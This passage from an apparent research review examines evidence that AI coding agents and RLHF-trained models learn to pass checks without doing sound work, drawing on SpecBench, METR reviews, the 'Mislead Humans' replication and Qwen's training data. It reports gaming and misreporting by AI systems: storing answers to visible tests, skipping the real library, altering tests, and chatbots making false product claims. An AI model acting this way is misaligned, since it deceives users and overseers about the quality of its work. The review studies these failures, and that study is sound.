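Zhao and colleagues call the gap a measure of reward hacking. The term fits in the broad sense that the program scores well without doing what the tests were meant to measure. But an agent that cannot combine features would produce the same gap as one that can but does not bother to. This matters for the argument about training, because selection can favour careless work over careful work only if the system is capable of both.

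Some of the results suggest that the gaps come from inability. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, although even the best models had some. When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many failures to combine features. They say the agent that wrote the database program was not deliberately gaming the tests.

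SpecBench also reports an experiment that partly separates the two explanations, in which tests of combined features were added to the visible suite while the held-out suite stayed the same. If an agent could combine features but had no reason to, the extra tests should close the gap. On the database project, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which is roughly one failed test. On the C compiler project, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet more demands on tightly connected code. On several other projects, it hardly changed. The gap therefore appears to reflect a lack of incentive on some projects and a lack of ability on others.

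A compiler that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision is a clearer case of missing incentive. The compiler is 186,000 lines long and passes all of the more than 900 C programs in the standard suite its developers used to check it. On SpecBench's C compiler project, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 held-out ones. Almost all of its 50 or so held-out failures involved invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that gives three inputs to a function that takes two. The standard suite checks only that valid programs run correctly. A model that can write the rest of a C compiler can surely make it count a function's inputs, so the most likely explanation is that nothing in the development process required this. The held-out score is, if anything, too high, because half of those tests came from the suite that the developers had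 already used.

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) compared the same agents with and without access to the tests. The agents were two versions of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. They had to rebuild a data table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. A library has no page of its own to click on, so the 222 tests of the table's behaviour ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

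In six runs, the agents never saw the tests and wrote real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of the 222. In twelve other runs, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, though not how the tests worked. In eleven of those runs, the agents used this feedback and scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the eleven, the agent had written at least one of the table's four main functions directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or did not exist. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. With the library's column-resizing code removed, one such program still passed all 29 resizing tests, while a program that used its library failed 12.

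Inability is a poor explanation for this result. Claude produced both a working library and a perfect score in four of its six runs with the tests, so it was possible to do both. The case is less clear for GPT-5.5, whose real libraries never passed more than 173 tests. But it could evidently write the missing behaviour, because the demonstration page contained it. In one run, GPT-5.5 stated a plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In half of the runs with tests, the instructions said that the tests were an aid and not the goal. GPT-5.5 used the tests in two of those runs and still neglected the library in both.

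When Claude had the tests, it never wrote test files of its own or the file needed to publish the library, so even the four sound libraries lacked them. Without the tests, it had always written the publishing file and ten or eleven test files. Holmström and Milgrom's model gives a reason to expect this pattern, because this work took effort and didn't raise the score.

The experiment covers one task and 18 runs, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. It also involved no training. The agents responded to a check they could see while working, and Ma and colleagues leave open whether earlier training caused this behaviour. Access to the tests did make the table's behaviour far more complete.

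Having agents check their own work is not clearly better. In the runs without access to the tests, the agents' own tests missed most of the interactive behaviour. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend a program in stages, reports that when an agent finished a stage with its own tests passing, the stage passed the hidden tests 52.7% of the time. If the previous stage had failed, the figure was 24.5%. Some of the agents' tests covered every stated requirement but expected the wrong result, so tests with full coverage can still pass faulty code.

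Hidden tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that incomplete work could pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, against 4.1% for an AI-assisted review. Others had tests that required details the instructions never mentioned, so correct work failed. Every SpecBench project comes with a reference program that passes both suites, but this doesn't prove that every correct solution would pass, so an unknown part of the gap may come from faulty tests.

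### Selection during search

SpecBench does not test whether training selects for defects, because Zhao and colleagues trained no models. Selection instead happened within each run, where an outer program asked the agent for one version after another and decided which to build on. The researchers compared three such programs. Linear always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also continues in a single line but keeps the version with the best visible score. AIDE can branch and concentrates on versions that score well.

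Longer searches did not reliably close the gaps, and the worst gaps often grew as the search went on. This suggests that the gaps were not only a sign of unfinished work. For example, in one AIDE run on the C compiler project, an early version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version only stored answers to the visible tests, and passed 97% of those and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the later version because its visible score was higher.

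Training on the same score would push in the same direction as the search, since both compare visible scores. But the search discards the losing programs without changing the model, while training changes what the model tends to produce on other tasks, which SpecBench does not measure. An episode like this is also not typical, since the researchers found few deliberate exploits.

Zhao and colleagues include an earlier version of the study as an appendix. It followed longer searches on a different kind of task, in which agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors. As a hidden measure, the researchers checked whether the new code sped up the training of a whole model. The gap between how often code improved on the visible measure and how often it improved on the hidden one grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Zhao and colleagues label all such cases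 reward hacking, which is too strong, because a piece of code can become much faster without noticeably speeding up the larger job it belongs to. Still, the widening gap shows that the visible score became a worse guide the longer the agents pursued it.

Zhao and colleagues have a commercial interest in AIDE, one of the three methods they compared. All four work for Weco AI, and Weco says in its documentation that its product uses "our AIDE algorithm". The results do not seem to favour AIDE. It gave the best held-out scores with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode, and the run that discarded a real compiler used AIDE.

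### Shortcuts that earned nothing

SWE-Marathon, published in June 2026, a month after SpecBench, provides contrary evidence on blatant gaming. Attempted shortcuts used less than half the tokens of honest work, but none of the shortcuts that agents submitted earned any reward. Training on these scores would have made those shortcuts rarer.

When honest work rarely succeeds, a shortcut can outscore it even if the shortcut is usually caught. In the 100-part example, careful work passed 80% of the time, so hasty work had to pass more often than that to outscore it. But none of the 13 combinations of agent and model that Desai and colleagues tested completed more than 30% of its attempts. On projects that hard, a shortcut that escaped detection a third of the time would outscore honest work. Harder tasks therefore need more reliable detection, and longer tasks are usually harder.

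Detection on this scale took a lot of work. Before releasing each project, the developers had an agent try to pass the tests without doing the job, and repaired the weaknesses it found. The records list 12 such repairs. Most projects also give agents some visible tests and keep stricter ones for the final score. A company that trains on thousands of tasks would have to do something similar for each one, although AI can do much of the searching for weaknesses.

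The benchmark's figures also suggest that sound work doesn't always take more tokens, even though shortcuts save them. Within each project, the fifth of attempts that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth that used the most, 8.3%. On one project, successful attempts used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. Agents that used very large numbers of tokens were often stuck, and one made the same call 877 times in a row.

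Under the same tests, GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%. How often a model exploits a weak check evidently depends on more than the check itself. Something in how the companies built these models must also matter a good deal, but the benchmark cannot show what it is.

Ordinary undetected defects are harder to count than shortcuts, but SWE-Marathon includes some examples. In one attempt to build a workplace chat service, the program passed its server tests, but a second agent that tried to use it in a browser found that users could not get past the registration window. In another attempt, an interpreter for WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run, passed 34,212 of the agent's own tests and failed none. It then failed the official tests, which included invalid inputs that the agent's tests had wrongly let through. The supervised C compiler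 had the same blind spot. In both attempts a broader check caught the defect before any reward was given, which is what a developer would want in training. Desai and colleagues judged that 524 of 526 failed attempts showed some weakness in how the agent had checked its work.

### What maintainers accept

A test suite, visible or hidden, can only find faults that someone thought to test for, but an experienced person reading the code can notice others. In March 2026 METR published a study in which it showed AI-written code to maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project.

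The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real problems from the history of well-known Python projects. A fix counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI patches (sets of code changes) by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They decided whether they would accept each patch and, if not, gave their main reason. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI.

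Maintainers also disagree about what counts as good code. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these when they reviewed them again, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

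The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- The code was of poor quality, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- The patch broke something elsewhere in the project.
- The patch did not properly fix the problem it was meant to fix.

The last two are undetected defects in the ordinary sense. Poor quality is more arguable, because a patch that works but ignores a project's conventions does what the issue asked for, though not everything a maintainer wants. How far METR's result supports the argument about unsound work therefore depends on which reasons one counts.

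METR does not claim the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The agents had one try, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after comments. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, the problems were old, and some maintainers may have recognised the human patches. The study covers one benchmark, and its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old.

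Comparing successive models gives more direct evidence about selection. If training against tests makes undetected defects more common, test scores should rise faster than maintainers' acceptance rates as companies do more of it. METR found that test scores rose about 10 points a year faster, but it regards this as weak evidence. Among the models that were the best of their time, the difference was only 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. Individual upgrades also give mixed evidence. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, more patches passed the tests, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the problem. From Claude 4 Opus to 4.5 Sonnet, the main improvement was in code quality, which the tests do not measure and so could not have rewarded. Anthropic may have achieved this through other kinds of training. Comparing finished models cannot isolate the effect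 of any one reward.

### Short patches and long ones

METR's patches were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, so a reviewer could read every line of most of them. Even on these short jobs, many faults got past the tests. Because the jobs were short, the study cannot show what happens as they grow.

METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), the source of the repair times given above, covered much bigger changes. It used 18 tasks from two large projects, and the human versions changed over 500 lines on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts. METR's own staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions in detail and found that none was fit to accept as it stood.

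| | METR, August 2025 | METR, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the human change | over 500 lines | about 17 lines |
| Models | one | five |
| Reviewers | METR staff | the projects' maintainers |
| AI submissions reviewed | 15, of which 4 passed the tests | 296, most of which passed the tests |
| Does a lack of new tests count against the work? | yes | no |
| Acceptable among those that passed the tests | none | about half, after adjustment |

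The comparison with the earlier study is too weak to show that AI work gets worse relative to its test results as it gets longer. Only four of the earlier study's submissions had passed the tests. If the true acceptance rate were one in two, there would still be a one in sixteen chance of all four being rejected. The earlier study also did not adjust for how strict its reviewers were, and METR warns that the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

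The reviewers also applied different standards. All four submissions that passed lacked adequate new tests, a fault that METR told the maintainers in the later study to ignore. Three of the four also had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and only one failed to do the main job. The missing tests can't be the whole explanation, because all 15 submissions had at least three of the five kinds of fault that METR looked for.

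In the earlier study, submissions that passed the tests and those that failed them had similar rates of most kinds of fault, apart from getting the main job wrong. Passing the tests was therefore little evidence about documentation or formatting. The agent never saw the tests, so it cannot have neglected documentation or formatting during the task in order to pass them. The numbers fit the weak version of the argument, in which training leaves unmeasured faults unchanged, and there is no sign that passing the tests came at the expense of other qualities.

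METR also estimated the task length, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. The benchmark covers a narrow range of task lengths, so METR is more confident that the tests give much too high a figure than it is in either number. Finding out whether the gap between the tests and the maintainers grows with task length would require the same reviewers to judge short and long work by the same model to the same standard.

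### Whether reviewers keep up

Zhao and colleagues assume that agents write more code than anyone can read, leaving the test suite as the only real check. Surveys of programmers suggest that this is partly true. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that …* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and so gains if people believe that human review is failing.

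In that survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Two thirds said the changes they review had become larger, and half said each developer was submitting at least 25% more changes. Some 38% said review had slowed since their organisation adopted AI, while 25% said it had sped up.

However, 82% of respondents said developers still read most or all AI-written code before accepting it. Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026) surveyed 500 engineering leaders and used a stricter standard. In that survey, 57% said that a person reviews every line, and 29% reported spending more time on review than before. Harness, which ran the survey with LeadDev, sells tools to software teams.

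In the survey that Kerner describes, 58% of respondents said that reviewers understand the purpose of an AI-written change but not every detail, and 11% said that reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly know enough to judge how a change affects the rest of the system. Reviewers without that knowledge would miss the kind of fault that was so common in SpecBench, where parts don't fit together correctly. 26% of respondents were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. These figures are people's impressions of their own workplaces, not measurements of how well they review.

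Reviewers seem to allow for the weakness of tests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept a change that had passed its automated checks, without asking for more explanation. For every type of change, reviewers who were less willing when AI had written it outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 were less willing and 21 more willing, and narrowest for added tests, at 81 against 39. Tests can confirm that refactored code still behaves as before, but not that it has become easier to work with, which is usually the point of refactoring. Some of this caution may be prejudice against AI, although METR's maintainers rejected many AI patches without being told who had written them.

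These surveys concern code written for real products. Human review of that code does not set the reward in training unless a developer feeds the verdicts back, so it matters to the argument mainly as a way for defects to come to light later. That also requires someone to record the defects that reviewers miss. In the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey, only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks the defects that reach users, and 24% said it keeps no measures of code review.

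## Training on human approval: the "Mislead Humans" experiment and its failed replication

SpecBench and METR's studies examined finished work and trained no models, so they cannot show whether rewarding models for human approval makes their work more convincing without making it better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this with human judges, though its models were small even for 2024. It reported that training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. A 2026 re-examination found faults in the training set-up that change what the experiment can show.

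In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the first model on the reward model's scores, because asking people to judge every attempt would cost too much.

### Two tasks and three rewards

In the first task, a model answered questions about long passages, most of them about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two possible answers, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' replies.

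The second task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed all of a problem's tests, an average of 34. Wen and colleagues had too little human feedback on these problems to train a reward model, so they imitated a hurried reviewer. Because their reviewers in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This check agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

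No person set the reward during training in either task. Afterwards, people judged the models' pre- and post-training answers to 250 questions without knowing which were which. For the first task, 35 judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. For the programming task, the ten judges were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

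| | Passages, reward learned from judgments of arguments | Passages, reward learned from Chatbot Arena | Programming, reward for the two easiest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong answers that judges accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

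Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reproduces some of the results, reports that it fell by 1.8 points under the Chatbot Arena reward. The last row of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the increase. After the model was trained on the first reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time.

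The judges were as diligent with the trained model's work as with the untrained model's. Those judging passages used their full three minutes in both cases, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for between 71% and 90% of the judges, depending on the reward, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

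Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models persuaded people. On the passages, the models invented statistics and chose misleading quotations. They also argued consistently for one answer, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from one answer to the other partway through. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but the judge rejected it because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

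The trained model's incorrect programs were generally harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. The tangled code was more likely a side effect of something else in the training than support for the strong version of the argument, in which training favours work that hides its defects. The reward came from two automatic tests, which gave readable and unreadable code the same score, so the model could not have increased its reward by confusing a reader. The reward did favour passing simple tests, which happened to be the kind that the judges wrote.

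For comparison, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with rewards for right answers in the first task and for programs that passed every test in the second. The models gave correct answers more often, and the share of wrong answers that judges accepted grew much less than under the original rewards. In the programming task, the judges' confidence also became a better predictor of whether their judgments were right.

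### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, originally wanted to build on the experiment. When they reran the code for the passages with the Chatbot Arena reward, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even before this training, the model had answered B in 88.5% of cases. A model that reads a passage and weighs two answers should not do that, so they went through the code and found three problems:

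- The reward model never received the passage. It had the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could not tell whether the argument was true.
- The model in training received only the beginning of the passage, up to a limit of 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened text was enough to settle each question, and for 86–88% of the questions it was not.
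- In the programming task, the code cut off about 35% of the prompts. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues described their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them, but the paper does not discuss the omission or the shortening. Chandna and colleagues consider both major bugs that a company training a real product would try to avoid.

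They then repeated the first task with the Chatbot Arena reward and gave both models the full passage. The original model, Llama 2, could not process texts that long, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the model reason before it answered, rewrote the reward model's instructions, and marked which quotations appeared in the passage. Accuracy now rose along with reward, from 49% to 72%, so the reward hacking had disappeared. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

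Because several things changed at once, Chandna and colleagues did another run with the newer model and the new instructions, but brought back the shortened passages and the uninformed reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage explains most of the gain. But the reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not appear in this run either. This does not fit their statement that these two faults were entirely responsible for the hacking. Either the newer model or the new instructions must have been enough to remove it, and they did not test the two separately.

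The definition also makes the result hard to interpret. With two possible answers, a model that guesses is right about half the time, and both the original model and the one in the extra run ended near that level. The difference between falling and flat accuracy is therefore a couple of percentage points. It matters far more whether the model's wrong answers had become more convincing to people, which Chandna and colleagues could not determine because they did not repeat the human study. They also reran only one of the three combinations of task and reward. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had an academic budget.

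They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, a kind of training that Cursor uses for Composer. But they question whether ordinary training with paid raters has the same effect, and how strong it is.

### The original authors' reply

The version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a response from Wen and colleagues, who say that the reward model's flaws were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a "model organism", a system that researchers build with a fault in order to study it. They still call the deception of the human judges unintended, because they neither told the model to deceive anyone nor explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and because they consider the reward model's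 flaws different enough from people's flaws.

Wen and colleagues defend withholding the passage from the reward model as a realistic simulation, since people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words and takes most adults around a quarter of an hour to read. The defense is therefore reasonable, because a judge with three minutes can read perhaps a fifth of the passage. But unlike the reward model, that judge can still look up a suspicious quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that the earlier research Wen and colleagues cite as a precedent gave its judges other help, such as an opponent who argued for the other answer and a tool that verified quotations.

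The defence of the shortened passages is weaker. Wen and colleagues say that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with less computing power than OpenAI or Anthropic may still have this problem. That may be true, but shortening what the model reads stops it from finding the right answer rather than simulating a hurried judge.

A commenter on the forum post objected that the paper had presented its set-up as natural, and that neither the commenter nor the papers citing it had treated the set-up as a model organism. The commenter seems to be right about this, since the paper contrasts itself with earlier work that used rewards "designed to be hacked".

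### What the two experiments leave untested

The argument about long tasks concerns a system that could do sound work and a check that cannot detect whether it has. In the original experiment, the model mostly could not do sound work. When a model cannot find out what is true, training can only make it more persuasive. The agent in SpecBench that fails to combine features also lacks the ability to do its task, but in this experiment the researchers' code had removed the ability.

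| | Reward model receives the passage | Reward model does not receive the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model receives the whole passage | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% (Chandna and colleagues) | Neither team tried this |
| Trained model receives a small part | Neither team tried this | Accuracy fell slightly as reward rose (Wen and colleagues); with a newer model, accuracy stayed near chance without reward hacking (Chandna and colleagues) |

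The top-right combination, a well-informed model and a judge who cannot check its answers, is the most informative for the argument. If accuracy rose there too, the model would be learning to answer correctly even though the judge could reward it only for being convincing. This could happen if true arguments are usually easier to make convincing than false ones.

The criticism weakens the programming result less. The reward used only two of about 34 tests, and the model saw most of the problem descriptions in full. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect in this task. When Wen and colleagues trained the same model on the full set of tests, correctness improved. If the same length limits applied in both cases, as seems likely, they cannot explain why only the full set of tests improved the programs. The evidence is still thin,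 because there were only ten judges and the increase in their error rates had a p-value of 0.049.

### When the model knows more than the judge

There is a theoretical reason to expect trouble in the untested combination. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training on feedback from a person who sees only part of what happened. Their example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. The person reads a log o and forms beliefs about the events s behind it. If G(s) is the true value of those events and B(s | o) is the probability the person gives them, the person judges the log to be worth

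Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over all the events s that the person considers possible.

Suppose a failed installation is worth −5 and leaving the computer alone is worth 0. If the log shows the error, the person rating it gives −5. If the log shows no error, the rater might think there is an 80% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 20% chance that it hid a failure, and so give −1. Hiding the error therefore raises the score by 4 points without improving the outcome. A more suspicious rater, who assumes a hidden failure whenever the log shows no error, would remove this incentive but would also give −5 to an assistant that had left the computer alone. That assistant would then have a reason to fill the log with needless detail to show that it had done no harm.

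Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that a system that looks as good as possible to the person either is as good as possible or shows at least one of these behaviours, provided that what the person sees depends only on what happened and not on chance. The proof applies to a system that has fully optimised its score, which real training rarely produces. It also assumes that the person does not learn how the system tends to behave. A person who knew exactly how it tends to behave, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled on average.

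*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the missing combination, using chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot could always give an accurate answer because it had the full list of each product's features, which the shopper did not have. During training, another AI model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper and rated the chatbot, either right after the conversation or, in a second version, after finding out whether the product it had bought met its requirement.

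Satisfaction rose during training on immediate ratings, but the shopper's real benefit fell. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a shopper who needed 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it. Satisfaction and benefit both rose during training on the later ratings.

Liang and colleagues tested the two chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated them almost the same, with 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the other. Once people knew whether their purchase met the requirement, the first chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. On a scale where a bad purchase scores −1, no purchase scores 0 and the cheapest suitable product scores 1, the average was −0.16 for the first and 0.43 for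 the second.

This is better evidence for the argument than the original experiment, because the chatbot could have told the truth and training made it less likely to. It also supports the main counterargument to some extent, since feedback given after the defect came to light corrected the behaviour. But the shopper discovered the defect at once and knew exactly which answer had caused it. The tests with people also used only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, and no human rated anything during training.

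### Other experiments with people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, came closer to using people as the source of the reward. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with AI models about political issues and reported their opinions before and after. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 further conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. They then had a chatbot produce at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

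For open-source models, this made the conversations 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. When the study's methods increased persuasion, they also systematically made the models' claims less accurate. The result shows that selecting for people's reactions can reduce accuracy when nothing in the selection measures accuracy. It does not show that a reward meant for accuracy would end up favouring persuasion, because persuasion was the goal. The method behind the 2.3-point gain also picked among replies without changing the model that wrote them.

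In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after hearing two AI debaters argue opposite sides than after hearing a single AI adviser. Among judges who began with mainstream views and stayed wrong, confidence also rose more after a single adviser than after a debate (20.0% against 9.9%). However, the debaters had not been trained against these judges, so the experiment does not show whether debate's advantage would last once a model had learned what persuades them.

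### Judges who can see everything

Chandna and colleagues' rerun suggests that a judge with access to the evidence rewards accuracy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that such a judge can still reward wrong answers. They trained a Google model on difficult mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model as the judge. The judge read each solution in full. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

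This matches the case in the 100-part example where an inspector opens a bad part but misses the fault. To reduce the problem, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model to act as a critic that pointed out errors to the judge. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers. But the critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words.

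How often real training resembles the original experiment therefore depends on what the judge receives and how much of it the judge can follow. Giving the judge all the evidence has become easier, because current models can take in texts far longer than 5,000 tokens, and a developer has little reason to leave any out. Following the evidence is harder on long tasks. A person cannot read 45,000 lines of code before giving each reward, and an AI judge that can read them may still miss a fault that depends on how distant parts of the program interact. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on each judgment. A minute may be enough to catch a serious mistake in an essay or a short function, but it is barely enough to read an agent's own summary of several hours of work.

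## Qwen's coding agents: training with imperfect tests

*The Verification Horizon* describes what happened when the Qwen Team used test results to reward coding agents, and how the team tried to fix the problems that appeared.

The team builds its training tasks from real changes to public software projects, each with a problem description, a fix and new tests. An automated pipeline restores the project to its state before the fix, and the agent must repair the code using the description. The agent gets full reward if its repair passes the new tests and none otherwise. Before using a task, the pipeline confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass with the original fix. This check shows that the tests distinguish one broken version from one working version, but they may not match the description and may let other wrong repairs through.

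### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when a wrong solution passes the tests. The agent gets the reward, and training makes the wrong approach more likely. A false negative occurs when a right solution fails, so training makes the right approach less likely.

The developers found both kinds of mismatch when they labelled a set of tasks by hand. In one task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required two operators it never mentioned, so an agent that wrote a perfect loop would fail. In another, the description was of a program that crashed when an optional component was missing, but the tests checked unrelated physics calculations, so the result didn't show whether the agent had fixed the crash. In a third, the tests required a message with a spelling mistake.

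Training can tolerate many such errors if they are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a simple condition from

J = (share of right solutions that pass) − (share of wrong solutions that pass).

If J is positive, training eliminates wrong solutions. If it is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, wrong solutions replace right ones. Tests that pass 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones have a J of 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4), so a model trained on them should still improve.

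The condition assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of passing, which isn't true of a fixed test suite. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, found that random checking errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may halt or reverse it. In one experiment it describes, a faulty checker accepted wrong arithmetic answers that contained the word "python". The trained model got 0.6% of its answers right, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it, because right answers earned more reward.

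The Qwen Team's first remedy was to remove bad tasks. A second agent explored each project, read its tests and judged whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. The developers compared its verdicts with human labels using the F1 score, which combines the share of the agent's positive verdicts that were right with the share of true positives it found. When the agent could see the original fix, it scored 91 out of 100 on clarity and 81 on whether the tests matched the instruction, which suggests that the match is harder to judge. Bad tasks were much more common among those that a Qwen model never solved, so some tasks that looked difficult were actually broken. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

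### Which shortcuts paid

Even a well-matched test suite can reward an agent for the wrong reason. The developers had an automated reviewer check training attempts for seven behaviours that might let an agent pass without doing the intended work. Overall, 60% of attempts passed.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code to suit the visible tests | 30% | 52% | −8 points |
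| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21% | 57% | −3 points |
| Shaping the work around how the grader might operate | 9% | 56% | −4 points |
| Altering the test set-up | 8% | 41% | −19 points |
| Looking up information about the fix elsewhere | 7% | 62% | +2 points |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4% | 72% | +12 points |
| Altering the tests or their expected results | 4% | 47% | −13 points |

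Training makes a shortcut more common only if it earns more reward than the alternatives. On these averages, retrieving an existing solution earned more, but overfitting to the visible tests did not. The developers had already deleted later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. They think measures like these removed much of the advantage of the shortcuts that now score below the average.

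But the averages don't prove that overfitting went unrewarded, because agents may overfit mainly on hard problems. Suppose an agent makes 500 attempts at easy problems, where honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and 500 at hard ones, where honest attempts pass 30% of the time. It overfits in 300 of the hard attempts, and 40% of those pass. The overall pass rate is then 63%, so the pass rate for overfitted attempts is 23 points below average, but 10 points above the rate for honest attempts at the same problems. GRPO, a widely used training method, compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce the overfitting.

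The associations in the table are also weak, and a shortcut with a low pass rate can still be rewarded often. Based on the table, about a quarter of rewarded attempts contained overfitting to the visible tests. Some of that code may still have been correct, since the reviewer recorded how the agent worked and not whether the result was right.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested more directly how much reward a shortcut has to earn for models to take it. They asked models whether a short program was correct. A model that answered "buggy" earned a reward r only if it supplied an input on which the program failed. A model that answered "correct" always earned b, because nothing checked this answer. It could therefore bluff by calling a buggy program correct and still earn b.

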